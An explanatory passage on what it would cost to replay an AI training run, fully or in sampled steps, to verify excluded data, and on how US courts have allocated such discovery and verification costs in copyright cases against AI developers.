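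## What would it cost to repeat a training run, in whole or in part?

An expert can replay a training run only if somebody supplies the chips, and a court will want to know the price before ordering it. The price depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations in the run. For a language model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the usual estimate is

$C \approx 6ND$

To predict the next token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations per weight. Calculating the gradient takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per weight for each token. This estimate leaves out some smaller calculations, such as comparing each token with the others in the text.

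### From operations to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars as follows:

$\text{cost} = \dfrac{C}{F \times u \times 3600} \times p$

Here $F$ is a GPU's peak number of operations per second, $u$ is the share of that peak it achieves in practice, and $p$ is the price of a GPU-hour. For an H100, $F$ is about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ in 16-bit formats.

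GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data, so $u$ is well below 1. Denain and Wu assume that $u$ is 15 to 35 per cent for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Donaghy and colleagues measured about 40 per cent for ordinary PyTorch on one machine with eight H100s, and 27 per cent on six machines joined by a slow network. The estimates below use 35 per cent.

Rental prices vary even more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide from the rental marketplace Akash, gives a range of about $2 to $12 per H100-hour and cites a market median of about $3.39. Amazon charges $5.97 for reserved, prepaid capacity, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents rose by 40 per cent during the shortage, so older estimates may be too low. At $3.40 an hour, a dollar buys about $3.7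 \times 10^{17}$ operations.

### A small model and the 70-billion-parameter model

Open-1B has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. By the formula, repeating that run would take $3.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 3,100 H100-hours, and cost about $10,500. Donaghy and colleagues' speed for ordinary PyTorch on a single machine implies a similar time of 3,090 hours.

The actual run took about 32,000 H100-hours, worth $109,000. The slow network increased the time by a factor of about 1.5, and exact repetition with hashing increased it by a further factor of 6.7. Auditing every step on separate H100s would avoid the network and take about 21,000 H100-hours, or $72,000.

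For the hypothetical developer's model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. An ordinary rerun would take 5.1 million H100-hours and cost about $17 million. The cost would fall to $9 million at 40 per cent efficiency and $2 per H100-hour, and rise to $42 million at 25 per cent efficiency and Amazon's price.

If exact repetition slowed this run as much as it slowed Open-1B, the cost would rise to $115 million. Donaghy and colleagues' reproducible 16-bit software was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on a single machine, without the slow network. At that slowdown, the cost would be about $210 million.

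### The experiments don't have to be repeated

The $17 million covers only the final run, which produces the finished model. Before that, a developer trains many smaller models to choose the final run's settings and data mix, and some of its larger runs fail or never lead to a product. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

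If the hypothetical developer's final run fell within that range, its total R&D compute would have cost between $75 million and $180 million. A developer that quoted the total as the price of a rerun would overstate it by a factor of four to ten, because the verifier already has the settings from the training record and doesn't need to repeat the experiments used to find them. Those experiments would become relevant only if an order barred the developer from reusing settings it had found with tainted data.

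Most staff costs also come from the earlier work, because repeating a documented run takes far fewer people than designing it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that R&D staff pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing the models it examined.

### A frontier model

The formula is harder to apply to the most capable current models because their makers seldom publish $N$ or $D$. Many of these models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and only the parameters used count towards $N$.

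Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI up to July 2026. By then, the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. These estimates spread the price of the chips over their working life and add the cost of energy. Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. If a run cost $500 million on the developer's own chips, a rerun on rented ones would cost about $1 billion, equivalent to some 300 million H100-hours.

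Company filings give only totals, but these are roughly consistent with that figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent that amount in the first half of 2026, and TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports another $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Much of this money pays for answering customers' requests. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on running models in 2025, so R&D took about 60 per cent of the two combined.

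If that split still held, and final runs took 10 to 23 per cent of R&D compute, Anthropic would have spent between $1.1 billion and $2.6 billion on final runs in nine months, or hundreds of millions of dollars per model if it trained several. This estimate is rough because it combines one company's 2025 split with other companies' ratios.

### Prices for three levels of checking

The cheapest check covers only the data and consists of hashing, a near-duplicate search and an embedding search. For the figures below, we assume that one processor core costs five cents an hour and can hash a gigabyte per second or search a megabyte per second for near-duplicates. We also assume that an embedding model with 100 million parameters reads the whole dataset, and that the frontier model's dataset contains 60 trillion tokens.

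| Model | H100-hours for a full rerun | Full rerun | 1 per cent replay | Manifest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B's design, ordinary software | 3,100 | $10,500 | $105 | $270 |
| Open-1B, exactly reproducible | 32,000 | $109,000 | $1,100 | $270 |
| 70 billion parameters, ordinary software | 5.1 million | $17 million | $170,000 | $9,000 |
| 70 billion parameters, exactly reproducible | 34 million | $115 million | $1.2 million | $9,000 |
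| Frontier model, ordinary software | About 300 million | $500 million to $1 billion | $5 million to $10 million | $36,000 |

These prices cover only computation. Hashing the hypothetical developer's 60 terabytes of text would cost less than a dollar, and the embedding model accounts for about $8,000 of the $9,000. A complete zero-knowledge proof of the 70-billion-parameter run would cost at least $86 billion if producing the proof slowed training 5,000-fold.

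### Storage

A checkpoint in Open-1B's format uses ten bytes per parameter, two for the weight and eight for the two running averages that make up the optimizer state. Each of Open-1B's checkpoints is therefore about 16 gigabytes, and all 810 fit into 13 terabytes.

A checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model would take up 700 gigabytes. If the developer saved one every 100 steps in its run of a million steps, it would need seven petabytes of storage. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, that would cost $140,000 a month. Over the 20 years of a typical FTC order, it would come to $34 million, twice the price of the run. Storing the training text would cost only $1,200 a month.

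Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 would cut the storage bill by 90 per cent but make replays more expensive. If the verifier checked 300 random steps, starting each replay from the nearest earlier checkpoint, it would recompute about 1.5 per cent of the run ($260,000) with checkpoints every 100 steps, and about 14 per cent ($2.3 million) with checkpoints every 1,000.

If the verifier finishes within a year, the more frequent checkpoints cost an extra $1.5 million to store and save about $2 million in replays. After that, the developer could delete most of them and keep their hashes. The court should approve the deletion first, because nobody can restart a run from a hash.

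### Staff, hardware and premises

Engineers have to install the old software, connect it to the data and investigate every mismatch. This work has no standard price. If specialists charge $400 an hour, three of them working for six weeks would cost $288,000, more than the computation for a 1 per cent replay. Two people spending three weeks on the manifest would cost $96,000, about ten times as much as the machines. The audit program that Donaghy and colleagues released with Open-1B would save much of the setup time.

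People may also have to read what the searches find. If an embedding search produced 1.5 million false alarms, reading them at a minute each and $50 an hour would cost $1.25 million.

An exact replay of a deterministic run needs the original type of GPU. Older chips are often cheap to rent while providers still offer them. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median rent for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. But once the original chips leave the market, the verifier can only use machines that someone has kept. The 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 16 H100s to hold its weights, gradients and optimizer state, and reserving that many for a year would cost about $480,000 at the median price.

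If the training data is confidential, guarded premises and isolated machines add to the cost. Renting a large cluster for a few months can cost more per hour than a developer pays under a long contract. According to TMTPost, Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5 billion in short-term commitments, at markedly higher prices than similar capacity under multi-year agreements. The verifier could save money by using the developer's own cluster, but would then have to make sure the developer couldn't interfere.

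It also makes sense to keep the checkpoints where they are, because copying all seven petabytes over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take 65 days, compared with 13 hours for the training text.

### Delay

Each training step depends on the result of the previous one, so a full rerun can't be split into parts that run at the same time. On 2,300 H100s, the hypothetical developer's run would take about three months. A replay of 1 per cent of the run can be split, because each stretch starts from its own checkpoint. The same cluster could finish it in about a day, and 64 H100s could finish it in about a month.

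If the developer can't release its model until the check is complete, lost sales may cost more than the computation. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a company of that size had to withhold a model that would bring in a fifth of its revenue, a three-month rerun would put $3.4 billion of sales at risk. The loss would be smaller if customers switched to the company's other models.

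### What has to be planned before training

Some records cost little to make during training but a lot to replace afterwards. The developer can hash each batch, log every restart, fix the order of the data and save the software environment for far less than the price of a rerun. Training deterministically on one type of GPU would add $1.7 million if it slowed the run by 10 per cent, but the verifier could then demand an exact match when replaying the run on the same hardware. Making the run reproducible on other hardware as well could add about $100 million.

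If the developer overwrote its intermediate checkpoints, the verifier can't replay selected stretches of the run for $170,000. If the run was deterministic and its records are complete, repeating the computation from the last surviving checkpoint, or from the start, can recreate the missing ones. That could cost the full $17 million.

Even a full repeat of an ordinary run would not recreate the original checkpoints. A statistical comparison with 19 reruns would cost about $330 million in computation.

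Spending more on computing power can't make up for every missing record. If the developer didn't log which documents it removed halfway through the run, more computing power won't establish when it removed them. It also won't prove that a manifest existed before training if the developer first filed it afterward.

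## Who should pay for repeating a run, and when is the demand disproportionate?

Repeating the hypothetical developer's run on ordinary software would cost about $17 million in computation. Who pays depends partly on how the demand arises. If the authors suspect that the replacement model was trained on their books, they might file a contempt motion or a new lawsuit and ask for a rerun in discovery, the stage when each side has to give the other relevant information. They would have to justify the request. Alternatively, a court order or settlement might keep the model off the market until the developer proves that it is clean.

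### A rerun as discovery

US federal courts presume that the party holding the information will pay to produce it, as the Supreme Court explained in *Oppenheimer Fund, Inc. v. Sanders* (1978). A judge can still protect that party from "undue burden or expense", for instance by making the requesting side pay.

In that case, investors suing a mutual fund needed a list of about 121,000 people to notify about their class action. Making the list meant sorting paper records by hand, punching up to 300,000 computer cards and writing new programs. This would cost more than $16,000, and the company that kept the records would have charged either side the same amount. The Court held that the task was part of running a class action, not discovery, and that the investors had to pay.

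Since 2015, Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has put more emphasis on proportionality. A judge considers the importance of the issues, the amount in controversy, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the discovery would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Gordon Rees' *Cost-Shifting in Federal Court Discovery* explains that Rule 26(c)(1)(B) now expressly mentions "the allocation of expenses". But the drafting committee did not intend to make cost-shifting routine. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) quotes the committee's note that a responding party still "ordinarily bears the costs".

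A well-known test for shifting the cost comes from a sex discrimination suit against the bank UBS. Laura Zubulake wanted emails that survived only on 94 backup tapes, and UBS estimated that restoring them would cost $175,000. Scheindlin (2003), in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, held that a court should consider shifting the cost only when data is relatively inaccessible, as it is on backup tapes. The judge should then weigh seven factors, roughly in this order of importance:

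1. How closely the request targets relevant information
2. Whether the information is available elsewhere
3. The cost compared with the amount in controversy
4. The cost compared with each side's resources
5. Each side's ability and incentive to control the cost
6. The importance of the issues
7. How much each side would benefit from the information

Scheindlin first made UBS pay to restore five of the tapes, which Zubulake chose, so that the court would not have to guess what was on them. According to eDiscovery Law's *Zubulake III* (2004), this sample cost $19,003 and produced about 600 relevant emails. UBS estimated that restoring and searching the remaining tapes would cost $165,955, plus lawyers' time. Scheindlin ordered Zubulake to pay a quarter of the $165,955, or about $41,000.

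### Rules written for stored files

These rules are designed for evidence that already exists and has to be found. Rule 34 lets a party inspect, copy, test or sample documents, data and objects that the other side controls. Courts generally don't read it as requiring a party to create new documents, and the result of a rerun doesn't exist until somebody does the computation.

The authors could rely on the words "test or sample". An expert can test a machine that allegedly injured someone, and could similarly load one of the developer's checkpoints and replay the next 100 steps. But a party normally pays its own expert, so this argument might win the authors access without making the developer pay.

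*Oppenheimer* also supports the developer's position. Anyone with the full training transcript can rent the same GPUs at a similar price, so a rerun would cost the authors about as much as the developer. The comparison is imperfect because the authors want to settle a disputed fact, while the investors only needed names and addresses. The Supreme Court also thought it unfair to make a defendant pay because of "a bare allegation of wrongdoing". The book case has moved beyond allegations, since the court has already ordered the developer to replace its model, but the court has not found that the developer broke that order.

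The distinction between accessible and inaccessible data doesn't work well for repeated runs either. The developer's checkpoints may be on ordinary disks, which would make them accessible. Under Scheindlin's test, the developer would then pay, and the judge would never consider the seven factors. That makes sense for email, where most of the expense comes from retrieving old files. But a checkpoint is easy to open, and nearly all the expense comes from the computation that follows.

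A sample of training steps is also less informative than a sample of backup tapes. Five tapes gave a fair idea of what the other 89 contained, because each was a snapshot of a whole email server. Finding no forbidden data in a few hundred training steps is almost no evidence that a novel wasn't hidden in another step.

### Proof as a condition of the order

If an order makes proof a condition of release, the developer pays for its own records and experts. The parties are then more likely to argue about the fees of the person who checks the proof.

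Under Rule 53, a judge can appoint a master, often a lawyer or retired judge, to handle matters the court can't address effectively and promptly. The master can take evidence and recommend findings. The judge sets the fee and divides it between the parties based on the nature and size of the dispute, their means, and how responsible each is for the need for a master. The hypothetical developer downloaded the books, so it should probably pay most or all of the fee. The judge can revise the split after deciding the dispute, which gives the authors a reason not to demand pointless checks.

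Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the court appoint its own expert. The expert reports to both sides, and either side can question the expert under oath. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert's fee in proportions the judge sets. A master could decide which parts of the run to check, and a court-appointed expert could then replay them.

A monitor supervises compliance for longer, often for years. Many monitors come from settlements in which the defendant agrees to pay, but judges have also imposed them. After Apple lost an antitrust case over e-books in 2013, the court appointed a monitor at Apple's expense. Apple objected to the monitor's fees, including an hourly rate of $1,100, but in 2015 an appeals court refused to remove the monitor. An order for clean retraining should therefore include a budget and a list of permitted checks.

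The developer should raise any objection about proportionality before the judge signs the order. Afterwards, the developer would have to ask the court to modify it under Rule 60(b), usually by showing that circumstances had changed significantly.

### What courts have ordered in AI cases

No court appears to have ordered an AI developer to repeat a training run. But judges have ruled on access to very large amounts of data, and they have generally allowed supervised access and samples rather than refusing access outright.

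In the New York Times' case against OpenAI, the parties agreed on rules for inspecting training data, and the court approved them on 4 October 2024. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), OpenAI provided a secure room, a computer and search tools. The newspapers' experts could run automated searches around the clock for several days if they gave notice, but they had to supply any additional software at their own expense. They could record statistics, such as the number of matches, but could not copy training text into their notes.

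On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines set aside for them, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to believe this was deliberate, but their experts had to redo much of the work. In early 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset under a sealed security protocol, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

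In a later dispute over ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million anonymised logs, but then wanted to search it and produce only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's *Order* required it to produce the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) objected later that month. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected the argument that producing the logs would invade users' privacy. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

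Judges depend heavily on what developers tell them about cost and feasibility. In July 2026, the New York Times and other publishers asked a court to sanction OpenAI, arguing that an employee's testimony showed the company could have provided the data they had sought for two years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the litigation, and there appear to be no reports of a ruling on the motion. A developer that says a replay is impossible should expect the other side to question its engineers about that claim.

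In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the publishers wanted users' conversations with Claude about song lyrics. The court's *Tentative rulings in Concord Music v Anthropic* (2025) suggested a random sample and told both sides to expect good but imperfect results. The parties agreed to assume that 0.006 per cent of conversations were relevant and to use a confidence level of 95 per cent, but they disagreed about the margin of error. If $p$ is the share of relevant conversations and $e$ is the margin of error as a fraction of that share, the required sample is approximately

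$n = \dfrac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{p\,e^2}$

Anthropic proposed a margin of error of 25 per cent, which requires about a million conversations. The publishers wanted 5 per cent and asked for 24.5 million, according to the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025). On 23 May 2025, Judge Susan van Keulen settled on about 11.3 per cent, or five million. Her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required Anthropic to draw half from before the lawsuit and half from after it. The order did not make the publishers pay for any of the sampling.

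That compromise suited a dispute about how often something happened, but it would be much less useful for proving that something was absent. Even if a sample of five million documents contained no forbidden ones, thousands could remain elsewhere in the hypothetical developer's dataset.

### Is $17 million too much?

If the authors asked for a full rerun at the developer's expense, they would argue that the developer caused the problem by downloading the books and controls nearly all the records. The developer also had the most control over the cost of a rerun, because it could have trained deterministically and saved frequent checkpoints.

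The authors could add that the $17 million rerun would cost less than 3 per cent of the amount at stake. The Anthropic book settlement came to roughly $3,000 a book, and at that rate the 200,000 books would be worth $600 million. Few novelists could pay for the rerun themselves, and Scheindlin warned that cost-shifting "may effectively end discovery" when private individuals sue large companies.

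The developer would reply that the comparison is very different if only one author complains. The rerun would then cost over 5,000 times the book's settlement value and 113 times $150,000, the maximum statutory damages under US copyright law for one wilfully infringed work.

The developer could also argue that the rerun would prove little. With ordinary software, a convincing statistical comparison would take 19 reruns and cost $330 million, and it would still be unlikely to detect a single book in the training data. The request does poorly on Scheindlin's two most important factors, because it is poorly targeted and cheaper sources of evidence are available.

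The developer has the better argument if the run used ordinary software. The authors' case is much stronger if the run was deterministic and the original type of GPU is still available. A complete replay would then cost about $19 million and could expose undeclared data in any step, even a single novel.

This discourages developers from making their runs easier to check, because doing so also makes a full replay easier to justify. A court can counteract this by requiring in its original order that the run be repeatable. If the developer then fails to provide a repeatable run, it should bear the consequences of the missing proof.

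### Starting with cheaper checks

It would probably be better to start with a small check, as with the five tapes in Zubulake's case, and go further only if it fails. The costs below use the computing prices and $400 hourly rate from the earlier estimates, and assume a checkpoint every 100 steps.

| Check | What triggers it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the manifest with the filed hash, account for all restarts, and search for near-copies | The developer says the model is clean | $105,000 |
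| Replay 300 random steps | Missing records, or a search that misses planted copies | $550,000 |
| Replay 100 more stretches of 100 steps each, chosen by the verifier | A step that fails again when the verifier repeats it | $270,000 |
| Repeat the whole run | Failures that the developer can't explain | $17 million to $19 million |

The developer should pay for the first three checks, because they test its claim and it controls how complete the records are. If its records are good, it would pay $105,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of a rerun.

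A single mismatch shouldn't immediately lead to the next check when the verifier has to allow for rounding. If an honest step exceeds the tolerance once in a thousand replays, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of 300 honest steps will fail. The verifier should repeat a failed step, preferably on different machines, before concluding that something is wrong.

The authors would rightly object to the first trigger, because a developer that left the books off its list and trained on them anyway could pass the records check, and nobody would replay its run. The random replay should therefore take place in every case. That would raise an honest developer's bill to about $650,000, still under 4 per cent of the cost of a rerun. An exact replay would probably expose a developer that had secretly put the whole collection back, although a replay that allows for rounding might not.

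The sequence still offers little to an author whose novel was used in only one training step, because the 300 replays would probably miss that step. Charging the developer $19 million to look for one $3,000 book would be hard to justify, and the author could hardly afford it.

Anyone who wants a complete rerun could pay for it in advance, and the developer would have to reimburse them if it reveals undeclared data. A group of publishers might accept the risk of not being reimbursed. The parties could write this arrangement into a settlement. In discovery, a judge would have to order it under the power to allocate expenses, and no court appears to have done so for a training run.

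If a developer must prove that it excluded the forbidden data before it can release the model, the verifier will rarely need to order a full rerun. A developer with failed checks it cannot explain has not met that condition. It can pay for a full rerun to try to prove its claim, or spend about the same amount training another model with better records.

### Trade secrets

Developers also object that a check would reveal trade secrets, such as where their data comes from and in what proportions they mix it. Courts usually respond by limiting who can see the material. In May 2025, the court in *Concord* let Anthropic restrict two training datasets to "attorneys' eyes only" because it considered such datasets competitively sensitive.

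In the newspapers' cases, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) let each receiving party name up to five in-house lawyers to see highly confidential material, provided they had no role in which they might use it for competitive or editorial decisions. The order generally barred all in-house lawyers from seeing contracts with third parties. A similar rule would protect the licences in a developer's lineage record.

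The rules for source code are stricter. In the book authors' cases against OpenAI, the *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) before Judge Wang provided for computers with no network connection. It limited access to outside lawyers and up to three outside experts for each receiving party.

These arrangements suit reading and searching, but a replay needs the code, data and weights together on at least 16 H100s. The verifier would have to work on the developer's cluster or in a neutral data centre. Only the hashes and the measured differences between weights would leave the site, just as only results leave under the 2024 inspection protocol. The verifier should immediately store a copy of each result where the developer's engineers can't erase it.

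Finding suitable experts may be harder, because many people who can replay a run of this size probably work for a competitor or might want to later. A court could appoint someone who agrees not to work on competing models for a fixed period, though the fee would presumably have to be higher as a result.

### Small developers

For a small developer, computing is rarely the main expense. The computing time to repeat a run the size of Open-1B's would cost far less than the specialists' fees. Judges can weigh these costs against what the developer can afford, because Rule 26 lists the parties' resources as a factor in proportionality. Scheindlin observed that a cost too high for one defendant could be "a drop in the bucket" for another.

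Small models also have the advantage that a complete check is affordable. Auditing every step of an exactly reproducible run like Open-1B's would cost about $72,000 in computation and would test the production claim more thoroughly than auditing a sample of steps from a frontier run.

Many small developers, however, adapt a model that another company made and have no records of what went into it. They could subpoena those records under Rule 45, but the rule protects those outside the lawsuit from significant expense, so the small developer might have to pay for the search. It would be safer to start from a model whose maker has published full training records.

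A wealthy competitor could also demand a rerun to exhaust a small developer's funds or learn its methods. In *Oppenheimer*, the Supreme Court noted that judges should refuse discovery when its purpose is to harass. Where the purpose is less clear, a judge could cap the total cost of checking, or let the developer withdraw the model instead of proving that it was retrained without the forbidden data.
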